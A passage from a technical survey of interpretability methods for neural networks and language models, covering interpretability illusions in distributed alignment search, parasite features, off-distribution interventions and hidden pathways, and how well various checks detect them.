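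Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues (2023) had already traced how this model picks the right name. In layers 7 and 8, attention heads, which move information between token positions, signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues ran distributed alignment search (DAS) on the neurons of this block, and separately on the hidden state leaving layer 8, searching each for one direction that encodes the position of the names.

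The block has 3,072 neurons and writes to a hidden state with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later in the network. These dimensions form the null space of the block's output weights. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lay in the null space and repeated the swap with the rest. Every part of the hidden state after layer 8 can affect some later component, so there they removed the part that has no effect on the three main name-copying heads.

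| What they swapped | Fall in the preference for the correct name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All neurons in the MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the hidden state after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole hidden state after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |

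A fall of more than 100% means the model now tends to prefer the wrong name. The direction in the MLP block has a part that cannot affect the output by itself, yet removing that part eliminates most of the direction's effect. Swapping the whole block slightly helps the model get the right answer. The direction in the hidden state behaves quite differently, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as a faithful representation of the names' positions.

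They also replaced the block's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore weak evidence about what the block has learned. They expect these directions in most MLP blocks that lie between two components where one passes information to the other through the hidden state. The block's neurons respond to whatever passes through, so some combination of them will track the signal, and the block's output weights can write in any direction, including the one that later components read.

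### Whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who included several of the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" and saw these directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. They pointed out that a network's activations need not avoid the null space of the next set of weights, so a faithful direction will often lie partly inside it.

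Their main example is h3 in the small network. The part of (0, 0, 1) outside the null space is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Using this vector for the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of 1.8, so h3 keeps only 20% of its effect and fails the test, even though it is the one direction that both sides consider faithful.

However, this figure depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a swap along the line that this vector spans, which requires a vector of length 1. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but the calculation gives the opposite result. The rescaled vector is (0, 2, 1)/√5, the swap changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 5, so h3 passes. The vector (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output, and both vectors lie along it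 once their null-space components are removed. The test therefore does not distinguish a faithful direction from a spurious one here. This still supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that overlap with the null space does not define an illusion, though for a different reason.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge a deeper difficulty with the example. We can also describe the hidden state using three other perpendicular directions, (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, −1). The first carries the input to the output, the second varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and the third affects the output but is always 0. The supposedly spurious direction, (1, 1, 0), now has the role that h3 had before, so calling h3 the real pathway assumes that individual units are the network's natural parts.

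For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues have a better reason to prefer one description. An equivalent change of coordinates would have to mix the neurons of an MLP block with signals that bypass the block. They argue that the boundaries between components are meaningful because attention heads and MLP blocks tend to do different jobs. The MLP block could also contain two real pathways whose effects normally cancel, with the swap disturbing only one of them. They find this unlikely because such directions turn up even with random weights, and because exact cancellation in block after block would be surprising.

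Wu and colleagues also objected to the experimental evidence. GPT-2 gets the task right about 92% of the time, so they interpreted an IIA of about 4% as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the search, they got an IIA of 4% in the MLP block and 70% in the hidden state. They warned that the preference measure can fall by half while the model's behaviour stays the same, for example when the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure. They argue that several components share this signal, so one that consistently removes half of the preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

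In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues found directions in GPT-2 XL that changed a recalled fact, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction fits a trivial algorithm, "return the source's answer", and would probably not work for other facts.

These objections give a careful user of DAS good reasons to reject the published examples. But they do not show that a spurious direction must score badly or fail on new inputs, and the one in the small network scores 100% on every input. Settling the matter would require a claim that is probably false to score highly on held-out data in a real language model.

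### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues describe such cases. They define a parasite feature as a coordinate that joins a discriminative direction to a steering direction when the two are causally independent in the network. A discriminative direction separates inputs that have some property from those that do not. Moving the hidden state along a steering direction changes the output predictably. Unlike h1 in the small network, the discriminative direction may be one the network uses for other purposes. The steering direction may also be active on ordinary inputs, whereas h2 was always inactive. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the earlier illusion as a special case of parasite features.

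A hidden state of two numbers, (g, n), is enough to show the mechanism. The first number, g, is −1 if a sentence is about a man and +1 if it is about a woman. The verb depends only on n, and is singular when n is negative and plural when n is positive. Every sentence has a singular subject, so n starts at −1. The false claim is that g determines the verb, so that sentences about men get singular verbs and sentences about women get plural ones.

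Swapping g itself does nothing, because n stays at −1. Now re-express the state with the map

z = (g, n − g),

whose inverse recovers n by adding the two coordinates. A base sentence about a man has the state (−1, −1), which becomes z = (−1, 0). A source sentence about a woman has the state (1, −1), which becomes z = (1, −2). Swapping the first coordinate gives z = (1, 0), and the inverse map turns this into g = 1 and n = 1. The verb becomes plural, as the false claim predicts. The change in g has carried n with it because the map holds n − g fixed, not n.

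| Base | Source | n after the swap | Verb | Verb under the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | +1 | plural | plural |
| woman | man | −3 | singular | singular |
| man | man | −1 | singular | singular |
| woman | woman | −1 | singular | plural |

The false claim holds on every pair whose values of g differ. When the values are the same, the swap changes nothing and the network gives its ordinary answer, which for women differs from what the claim predicts. A researcher who tests only pairs with different values would report an IIA of 100%, but checking the network's ordinary outputs as well would immediately show that it does not follow the claimed rule.

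Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can do the same in a hidden state of any size if three assumptions hold.

- Steerability: there is a steering direction for the output in question. Beyond a threshold δ_steer on one side the network gives one output, and beyond −δ_steer on the other side it gives the alternative.
- Discrimination: there is a discriminative direction for the property in question. Inputs with the property lie above a threshold δ_disc along it, and inputs without the property lie below −δ_disc.
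- Sufficient separation: the two directions are not parallel, and gap/spread > (max + δ_steer)/(2·δ_disc).

In the last condition, "gap" is the smallest distance between an ordinary hidden state and a steering threshold, and "max" is the furthest any ordinary hidden state lies along the steering direction. "Spread" is the largest difference along the discriminative direction between two inputs of the same class.

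The proof starts from what a linear map does when one swaps its first coordinate:

new state = base + [r·(source − base)] w.

The map measures the difference between the inputs along r and adds it back along w. For an invertible linear map, the only restriction on this pair is that r·w = 1. Sutter and colleagues set r to the discriminative direction. If the steering direction is perpendicular to r, they set w to the discriminative direction plus λ times the steering direction. The swap then moves the state along the steering direction by λ times the measured difference. In the two-number case, λ is 1.

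λ must be large enough that a swap between classes changes the output, and small enough that a swap within a class does not. The separation condition guarantees that such a λ exists. For example, suppose that g varies between 0.9 and 1.1 for women and between −1.1 and −0.9 for men, that n is still −1, and that δ_steer is 0.5. Then the gap is 0.5, the spread is 0.2 and max is 1, so any λ between 1.5/1.8 ≈ 0.83 and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 works. With λ = 1, a swap from a woman to a man moves n to at least 0.8, while a swap between two men moves it by at most 0.2.

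The last step of the proof also requires the network to give the algorithm's answer on ordinary inputs, a condition the theorem does not list. The proof shows that the output does not change for two inputs of the same class, which matches the algorithm only if that condition holds. The gender example violates it, as the last row of the table shows. The theorem is therefore most worrying for algorithms that get the task right, which are the kind researchers normally propose.

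Rotations are harder to exploit because they read and write along the same direction, so r = w. In the two-number case, the best compromise is a direction halfway between g and n. Swapping the value along it between a man and a woman moves n by half the difference in g, from −1 to 0, which leaves the verb undetermined. If g were ±2 instead of ±1, the same swap would move n from −1 to +1, and the false claim would pass the test. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem along these lines for rotations, which requires the discriminative direction to separate the classes by more than the whole range the steering direction has to cover (δ_disc > max + δ_steer). The theorem also limits how much inputs of the same class may vary along either direction.

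### Making gender control the verb

Sutter and colleagues tested whether DAS finds such maps in practice, using a map class only slightly larger than the rotations. Each map rotates the hidden state, then applies an invertible linear map to two of the new coordinates and leaves the others unchanged. The intervention swaps the first of those two coordinates.

Their first experiment trained Pythia-1b on the false rule from the example above, using only singular subjects. They trained on 400 sentence pairs and tested on 50 new ones. With the slightly larger class, they found coordinates that strongly affected the verb, while rotations affected it less strongly and less consistently. For pairs that shared a gender, the training target was no change in the verb. The experiment therefore tested whether gender could push the verb in either direction, not whether the model followed the complete false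 rule.

The measure of success was how much a swap multiplies the odds of the intended verb form. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best layer gave roughly an 8-fold increase with rotations and a 17-fold increase with the larger class. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were about 13 and 12, so a plain rotation fit the false rule just as well there. A 13-fold increase need not change the preferred verb, because the singular may have been more than 13 times as likely to begin with. An increase in the odds shows that the swap pushes the output in the intended direction, which is a weaker result than a high IIA.

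Another experiment used the false rule that a sentence's topic determines its sentiment, with entertainment positive and food negative, whatever the adjectives. Llama-3.1-8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and then completed a statement about their overall sentiment. When the source was about breakfast and the base about a concert, the swap was supposed to make "negative" more likely, even though both sentences expressed praise. On average, swaps multiplied the probability of the intended word relative to the other word by about 37.

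All the nouns and adjectives in the test were new. Testing on new names had shown that the non-linear maps for indirect object identification partly memorised their inputs. New words don't expose a parasite feature in this way, because it doesn't rely on memorisation. The model already represents food and entertainment differently, and this difference extends to words that weren't used to train the map.

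### The carry digit

A hypothesis that researchers had considered plausible is a more troubling case than the implausible one that gender decides whether a verb is plural. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, includes a candidate algorithm for adding two-digit numbers that has a variable for carrying the one. The algorithm adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, then increases the tens by one if the ones digits add up to 10 or more.

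If the base is 27 + 64 = 91, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11 = 29, which has none, swapping the carry should turn 91 into 81. Llama-3.1-8B solves more than 99% of such problems, but searches using rotations had failed to find a carry variable in it. Using their slightly larger map class, Sutter and colleagues found a coordinate that passed the test with high accuracy, most clearly in layer 20. They trained on 34,400 pairs and tested on 1,000 others. By the usual standard, this would count as finding the carry variable, and one could blame the earlier failures on maps that were too simple.

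With the same model, layer and training method, they then looked for a coordinate through which the carry changes the answer by 1 instead of 10, then by 2, and so on up to 9. No sensible algorithm for addition uses the carry this way, yet every search succeeded, with at least 96.6% accuracy. If swapping the carry can change 91 to 88 as reliably as it can change 91 to 81, then changing it to 81 is no longer evidence that the model carries the one in this way. The searches show only that layer 20 distinguishes problems with a carry from those without one, and that for each amount from 1 to 10, some direction there can shift the answer by that amount.

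Sutter and colleagues also deleted the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found for the carry. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random two-dimensional subspaces in the same layer left accuracy at 99.12% on average over ten trials, with a variation of 0.13 points. The drop is a little larger than chance would suggest, but a model that relied on this subspace for its carries should make many more mistakes, because a carry changes the tens digit in 45% of additions if all ones digits are equally common.

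Deleting the subspace is not a conclusive test, because when one component of a language model stops working, later ones sometimes compensate. A model might therefore normally use a subspace and still perform the task without it. Sutter and colleagues accept this and describe the result as strong evidence, not proof. No similar test is possible for the gender rule, because the model never follows that rule.

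### Plotting outputs across the subspace

Plotting the network's behavior throughout the two-dimensional subspace gives a more direct diagnosis. Sutter and colleagues laid a grid over the two coordinates that their map had learned. At each grid point, they took a random test prompt, set its coordinates to that point, let the network finish running, and recorded how the output changed. They then marked on the same plot where unmodified prompts lie.

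The two-number case illustrates the result. In the coordinates z, sentences about men are at (−1, 0) and sentences about women are at (1, −2), so the two groups differ along one diagonal of the plot. Since n is the sum of the two coordinates, the verb changes along the other diagonal, from singular below the line z1 + z2 = 0 to plural above it. Both groups lie below the line. Swapping z1 moves a sentence about a man from (−1, 0) across the line to (1, 0), where neither group lies.

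The plots for gender in Pythia-1b and for the carry digit in Llama-3.1-8B both have this form. Unmodified prompts fall into two clean clusters along one diagonal, both within a region where the output does not change. Moving along the other diagonal leads to the regions where the verb changes number or the sum changes by 10.

For comparison, Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map on subject-verb number agreement, a rule that Pythia-1b does follow. The swap increased the odds of the intended verb about 74-fold. In this plot, prompts lie in the region of verbs that match their subjects in number. A single direction can therefore both separate the prompts and change the output, and a swap moves a prompt into a region that prompts of the other kind already occupy.

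Sutter and colleagues treat a right angle between the discriminative and steering directions as a sign of a parasite feature, although their definition of one does not require a right angle. An invertible linear map can change the angle, but it cannot move two clusters from the same side of a straight boundary to opposite sides. The location of the prompts relative to the output regions is therefore better evidence than the angle.

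This suggests a simple check that needs no plot, which is to swap both coordinates together instead of only the first. In the two-number case, the base then gets the source's g and n. Since n is −1 in both sentences, the verb stays singular and the apparent effect disappears. The same happens in Makelov and colleagues' small network, where swapping h1 and h2 together gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1. In GPT-2, swapping the entire MLP block also removed the effect of the direction inside it, while swapping the entire hidden state after layer 8 preserved most of the effect of the faithful direction. The effect could also disappear in a network with two real pathways that normally cancel, so failing this check calls for further investigation but does not prove that the direction is spurious.

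The swapped state can also look normal. In the two-number case, the swapped state is (1, 1), which a sentence about several women would also produce. A rule against unusual hidden states would exclude the small network's illusion, where h2 becomes active for the first time, but it might not exclude a parasite feature whose steering direction is active on other inputs.

### When two directions are causally independent

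The definition of a parasite feature depends on the discriminative and steering directions being causally independent, a term Sutter and colleagues say they use informally. Causal independence is hard to define here because changing one coordinate in the swap changes the output. Someone who accepts that coordinate as a natural part of the network could say that the swap has revealed a causal connection, much as Wu and colleagues said about the earlier illusion.

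Sutter and colleagues offer two conditions that they think should usually be sufficient. The first concerns the data and requires the two directions to track unrelated concepts, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, so a competent model should process them separately. The second requires that moving the hidden state along the discriminative direction does not affect where the steering direction changes the output. Neither condition is necessary, since a model may process two related concepts separately, or may let two directions interact and correct for the interaction elsewhere.

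The first condition assumes something about what the model has learned, which is often what researchers are trying to find out. A model trained on biased text might use gender where it should not, so it would be a mistake to dismiss a direction as parasitic because a competent model would not need it. The second condition is easier to test. In the two-number case, changing g while holding n fixed never affects the verb. But this test requires someone to choose to hold n fixed rather than n − g, which is again a choice of map. The network's ordinary behaviour can help with that choice, because the verb follows n whatever g is, across sentences with singular and plural subjects.

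The carry digit is harder to judge than gender because arithmetic relates a carry to a tens digit, so the first condition does not apply. The evidence for a parasite is the plot, the deletion and the success of the searches for changes other than 10. Together they make it unlikely that Llama-3.1-8B uses this coordinate to carry the one. The model may still have a carry variable, and Sutter and colleagues note that it could store one non-linearly, where their maps would not find it.

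## Interventions that push the network into states it never reaches

In Makelov and colleagues' small network, the misleading swap produced the hidden state (3, 2, 1). Every input produces a hidden state of the form (x, 0, x), so the swap created an off-distribution state, meaning one that no ordinary input produces. A swap can do this even when the base and the source are both ordinary inputs. The network's response to such a state may reveal little about how it normally works.

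### How a swap leaves the ordinary states

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, and ordinary inputs produce only states on a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). The base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0) both lie on the circle. Copying the first coordinate from source to base gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Swapping the base and source gives (0, 0), which is inside it. Each coordinate value in these new states occurs on some input, but the combinations never do, because on a circle each coordinate limits the values of the other.

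Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this. Swapping coordinates between ordinary states always gives another ordinary state only if every value of each coordinate occurs with every combination of values of the others. If the ordinary states form a convex shape, that shape must be a box whose sides line up with the coordinates, so a disc or an ellipse fails the condition.

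The right map can sometimes ensure that every swap produces a state the network ordinarily reaches. After the 20-degree rotation of the "p and q" network, the four ordinary states are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), so every swap produces one of those four. But if the ordinary states form a circle, they still form a circle after any rotation, and the only safe swap copies both coordinates at once.

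The circle on which language models place the days of the week is a real example. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the hidden states of questions with the same answer. They moved the hidden state from one average to another in small steps. When they followed the loop of averages, the model's answer passed through the days in between. When they took a straight line through the loop's interior, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. In some tasks, unrelated words near the middle of the line together became more probable than any single sensible answer. They moved the state gradually rather than swapping it, but a swap that copied only one of the loop's coordinates could also put the state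 in the interior.

### Right answers through unused units

Grant and colleagues constructed a network in which an intervention produces the predicted answer through a unit that ordinary inputs never activate. The hidden state has four numbers, and the next layer has three units:

u1 = ReLU(0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

u2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)

u3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network answers A if the three units add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. Mean-difference patching intervenes by adding the average difference between the hidden states of two classes. Here that difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding it to a B state should change the answer to A.

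| Hidden state | u1 | u2 | u3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0), ordinary A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0), ordinary A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 0), ordinary B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1), ordinary B | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), first B state after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5), second B state after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention works on both B states. On the first, the answer changes only because of u3, which is 0 on every ordinary input. Grant and colleagues call a unit, direction or circuit like this a hidden pathway. On the second, the answer changes through u1, which some ordinary A inputs also use. A researcher who looks only at the answers cannot tell these cases apart.

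If no training input activates u3, training does not directly shape how u3 affects the answer, so any agreement between that effect and an algorithm may be a coincidence. An optimiser that searches many possible interventions can find such coincidences.

An off-distribution state can also change the network's behaviour in ways that the experiment does not reveal. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a number that represents the context. After patching, the first B state gives A when this number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Ordinary states give C only when the number exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only contexts below 0.75 would see nothing wrong. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and point out that nobody can test every context.

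### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues used the Earth Mover's Distance to find out how often interventions produce unusual states. This measure pairs up the points in two sets so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible, then takes the average of those distances. They compared states after an intervention with ordinary states, and used the distance between two sets of ordinary states as a baseline.

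Grant and colleagues applied this measure to mean-difference patching and sparse autoencoders in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and to distributed alignment search (DAS) in another Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters. All three methods moved hidden states further than the baseline. For the autoencoders, the intervention only replaced a hidden state with its reconstruction, so the divergence was reconstruction error. They stress that these results do not show that conclusions drawn with the methods are wrong.

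Some divergence is harmless because later layers ignore it. A change v has no effect on the rest of the network, ψ, if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every hidden state x under consideration.

For example, suppose later layers use only the sign of one coordinate, while its size tracks another variable. Swapping this coordinate between two inputs where it has the same sign can create a combination of values that never occurs, without changing the output. Divergence is pernicious when it activates hidden pathways or causes dormant changes.

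Whether a change is harmful depends on the claim. A change that cancels out before the output does no harm to a claim about the whole of ψ, but it could mislead someone studying a layer inside ψ. Grant and colleagues therefore offer no general rule for telling harmful changes from harmless ones, but they propose an approximate test for cases where any effect on the output counts as harm. The test estimates which part of a patched state lies outside the nearby ordinary states, adds that part to other ordinary states, and checks whether their outputs change.

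### Training the map to stay close to ordinary states

The remedy that Grant and colleagues propose is to train alignment maps whose swaps produce more ordinary states. For each swap, they look for inputs on which the algorithm's variables naturally have the values that the swap is supposed to produce. They average the hidden states of those inputs to get a target t, and penalise the distance between t and the swapped state s:

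penalty = ½‖s − t‖² − ½ cos(s, t).

In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding a small multiple of this penalty to the usual DAS loss reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Another experiment applied the penalty only to the coordinates assigned to variables, using artificial hidden states with two meaningful dimensions and 16 dimensions of noise. Training on this penalty alone gave an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the ordinary DAS loss, while IIA stayed above 99%.

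The resulting maps also worked better on classes not used in training. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on these classes, but the effect was modest. An increase of 0.1 in the distance went with a fall of about 3 percentage points in IIA.

The penalty requires inputs that naturally have the desired combination of values. For the language model, Grant and colleagues had to generate extra inputs because the dataset contained few suitable ones. If the combination is impossible, as with S1 = 9 when a = 1 and b = 2, the penalty has no target. The penalty also reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, so a small remaining divergence could still activate a hidden pathway.

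### Planting hidden pathways to get known answers

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions depend on hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added such pathways to four pretrained language models, from GPT-2 Small to Qwen2.5-7B. They used two tasks, subject-verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

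Each added unit responds to one direction in the activity of a later layer. Its threshold is slightly higher than the largest value that any benchmark prompt produces in that direction, so the unit stays at 0 on those prompts and doesn't change the model's answers. An intervention can push the activity past the threshold, and the unit then influences the answer. Liu and Chen run every intervention twice, with the added pathways on and off. An intervention that gives the predicted answer only when they are on is a wrong-mechanism success.

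In the four types of pathway, new units either act on the answer directly or drive one, 64, or 128 existing neurons. In the 128-neuron type, each neuron stays within its range on benchmark prompts, and only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen then tested how well various measures distinguish wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They report AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The ranges below cover both tasks and all four models.

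| Added pathway | Distance from nearby ordinary states | Clamping neurons | Projecting, then clamping |
|---|---|---|---|
| New units | 0.21–0.60 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| One existing neuron | 0.26–0.59 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
| 64 existing neurons | 0.23–0.62 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| 128 neurons within their usual ranges | 0.20–0.54 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

### Why distance fails

Distance shows how unusual the changed hidden state is, but not whether the unusual part affects later layers. A large change in a direction that doesn't affect those layers looks just as suspicious as one that activates a hidden pathway. In a small artificial network, when Liu and Chen set the threshold for each distance measure low enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases, the measures also flagged 93–100% of the harmless ones.

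On the pronoun task, distance from the ordinary states did worse than guessing in every model, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to those states than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a hidden pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much ordinary states vary in each direction, scored from 0.28 to 0.82, and the approximate test by Grant and colleagues scored from 0.23 to 0.87.

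These results cast doubt on checks that researchers already use. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) labels a patched activation pernicious if its Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold and the patch has at least 10% of the effect it could have. But a patch that replaces the right variable should have a large effect, so this rule can wrongly label a successful patch pernicious if its activation is unusual in some harmless way. The rule also misses any hidden pathway that a small change can activate.

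*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that its interventions in Gemma 3 cause changes similar in size to the natural variation between prompts. Its more useful evidence is that equally large changes at other token positions did not have the same effect. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, but there could still be a hidden pathway that depends on the one position that mattered.

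### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own measure, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, examines the layers after the intervention. For each neuron in the later MLP blocks, they record the range of values it takes on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer. They repeat the intervention while clamping every neuron to its range, and calculate

contribution = (support for the answer lost through clamping) ÷ (typical support on ordinary prompts).

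Support here means how strongly the model prefers its answer to the alternative. If clamping does not reduce it, the contribution is 0.

In the network by Grant and colleagues, for example, u3 is always 0 on inputs with answer A, so clamping removes the whole effect of patching the first B state. For the second B state, u1 is 0.25, which is within its usual range of 0 to 0.25, so clamping changes nothing. The measure therefore distinguishes two successful patches that produce the same output.

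Clamping would miss a state in which u1 is 0.25 and u2 is 0.5, because each value is normal for an A input, though no A input produces both. This is why clamping does poorly on the 128-neuron pathways in most of the models. Liu and Chen also tried moving each layer's activity towards the most similar ordinary activity before clamping it. This helped on most of the difficult cases, but the score was still 0.48 for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.57 for pronouns in GPT-2.

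The high scores on the other pathways partly reflect how Liu and Chen built the test. They decide whether a success is genuine by switching the new unit off, and clamping the unit to its usual value of 0 is almost the same thing. They therefore treat these cases as a basic check that the method works. The scores also vary between runs. When they repeated one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware, the score for clamping fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

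### How readily DAS uses hidden pathways

Liu and Chen trained DAS on the models with added pathways. On the pronoun task, the first three types of pathway supplied most of the support for the answer in 81–100% of DAS's successes, depending on the model. On subject-verb agreement, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. These results show that DAS will use a hidden pathway when a convenient one exists, but not how common such pathways are, since Liu and Chen designed theirs to have a strong effect.

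In GPT-2, they then penalised DAS for producing unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task, the share of successes that relied mainly on the added pathways fell from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty did not help when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still relied mainly on the added pathways.

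In the unmodified models, clamping rarely removed much support. At most 0.8% of successful interventions by standard methods lost more support than is typical on ordinary prompts. The exception was DAS in Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen excluded its usual direction and the one or four directions in which hidden states vary most. On subject-verb agreement, about 30% of these successes lost more than the typical amount. Those successes may depend on a mechanism that the model does not normally use, but later layers might also have reacted to the clamping itself.

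The low figures for standard methods are evidence only against pathways that push individual neurons out of range. In models with added pathways, the same threshold caught 80–94% of interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism by pushing individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those where only the combination of neuron values was unusual. The method also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss pathways through attention or at other positions.

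### Whether causal claims should cover these states

One could reply that causal claims are supposed to cover states that a system does not normally reach. When we set S1 to 9 on the input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm itself enters a state it could not reach without the intervention, because 1 + 2 is not 9. Interventions exist to separate a variable from its usual causes, so we cannot reject one just because it creates a new combination. Wu and colleagues take a similar view of the subspace illusion and write that a well-supported example would be evidence of "latent causal structure".

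A ban on off-distribution states would also weaken many tests. In the rotated "p and q" network, every swap leads to the hidden state of some ordinary input, so the network must return its usual answer for that input. Such a swap shows that the coordinates recombine as p and q do, but it does not test the later computation on a new hidden state. The same is true of any network whose whole computation passes through one hidden state, if researchers allow only swaps that lead to ordinary states.

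Wu and colleagues also defended interchange interventions by arguing that they stay "by construction" among the states that inputs produce. This is true when one swaps a layer's entire hidden state, but not when one swaps only part of it. The state (3, 2, 1) is a counterexample from the network they were discussing. Christopher Potts co-wrote both their reply and the later paper by Grant and colleagues, which shows that interventions commonly produce states outside this set.

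Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether a claim is about control or about ordinary processing. The claim that changing this coordinate controls the verb can be true even if the control works through a hidden pathway, and Liu and Chen accept off-distribution computation as evidence for claims of this kind. But if the claim is that the network ordinarily uses this coordinate to choose the verb, an intervention that succeeds through a unit that ordinary inputs never activate does not support it. A failed intervention can be equally uninformative. The ReLU network for hierarchical equality gave the wrong answer when h1 and h2 were both 1, although it follows the algorithm on every state that inputs can produce.

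A test of activity in later layers can accommodate both sides of the argument. Suppose the later layers of an adding network use only S1 and c. With S1 = 9 and c = 3, they should behave as they do on the ordinary input (4, 5, 3), even if the hidden state still contains traces of a = 1 and b = 2. The hypothesis allows an unusual hidden state but predicts ordinary activity afterwards. It loses support if the answer depends on unusual activity in later layers, provided the ranges of ordinary activity were recorded on enough inputs. Liu and Chen's added units, for example, are silent on the benchmark prompts, but other prompts might activate them.

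### Which formal definitions admit off-distribution states

The definitions of causal abstraction differ in how far they extend beyond the states that inputs produce.

| Definition | Off-distribution states it covers |
|---|---|
| Exact transformation | Any that the chosen interventions create |
| Constructive abstraction, Beckers and Halpern's version | All of them, because every value of every group needs a translation |
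| Constructive abstraction with partial functions | Those whose values have a translation |
| Interchange abstraction | New combinations of values that each occur on some input |
| Approximate transformation | Those to which the researcher gives a positive probability |

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* contrasts exact transformation, which allows off-distribution interventions in general, with constructive abstraction, where what happens on actual inputs constrains the interventions. But this constraint applies to each group of network variables separately. Two groups can take their values from different inputs, so the network's complete state may still be one that no single input produces. Lorenz and Tull make this explicit by defining interchange abstraction as constructive abstraction restricted to states that combine values in this way.

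Using a partial function to translate network states does not automatically exempt the untranslatable states from the test. Under the convention that Geiger and colleagues adopt, the equation counts as false if a permitted intervention leads to a state with no translation. A researcher can exclude such a state only by excluding the intervention that produces it. In an approximate transformation, this means giving the intervention a probability of zero, so a reported score is hard to interpret without the distribution over interventions.

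## Which inputs the abstraction must hold on

The input support is the set of inputs over which a researcher asserts or tests an abstraction. If those inputs are too similar, a test can confirm a false claim even when it uses only ordinary hidden states. In *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen describes an abstraction that passes every test on a support of two inputs, although it attributes the output to a variable that has no effect on it.

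### Two variables that are always equal

Jørgensen's low-level model has two inputs, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. X3 copies X1, X4 copies X2, and the output X5 copies X3, so X2 has no effect on the output. The high-level model is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and the output Y3 copies Y2. The mapping correctly matches Y2 to X3 and Y3 to X5, but it matches Y1 to X2, the irrelevant input.

Suppose only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur. On (0, 0), every variable in both models is 0. If we set Y2 to 1, Y3 becomes 1, and if we set X3 to 1, X5 becomes 1. The models agree on (1, 1) in the same way. The abstraction therefore holds under every intervention on Y2, just as it would if Y1 corresponded to X1.

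The input (0, 1) changes the verdict.

| Input (X1, X2) | Actual output | Prediction if Y1 is X1 | Prediction if Y1 is X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

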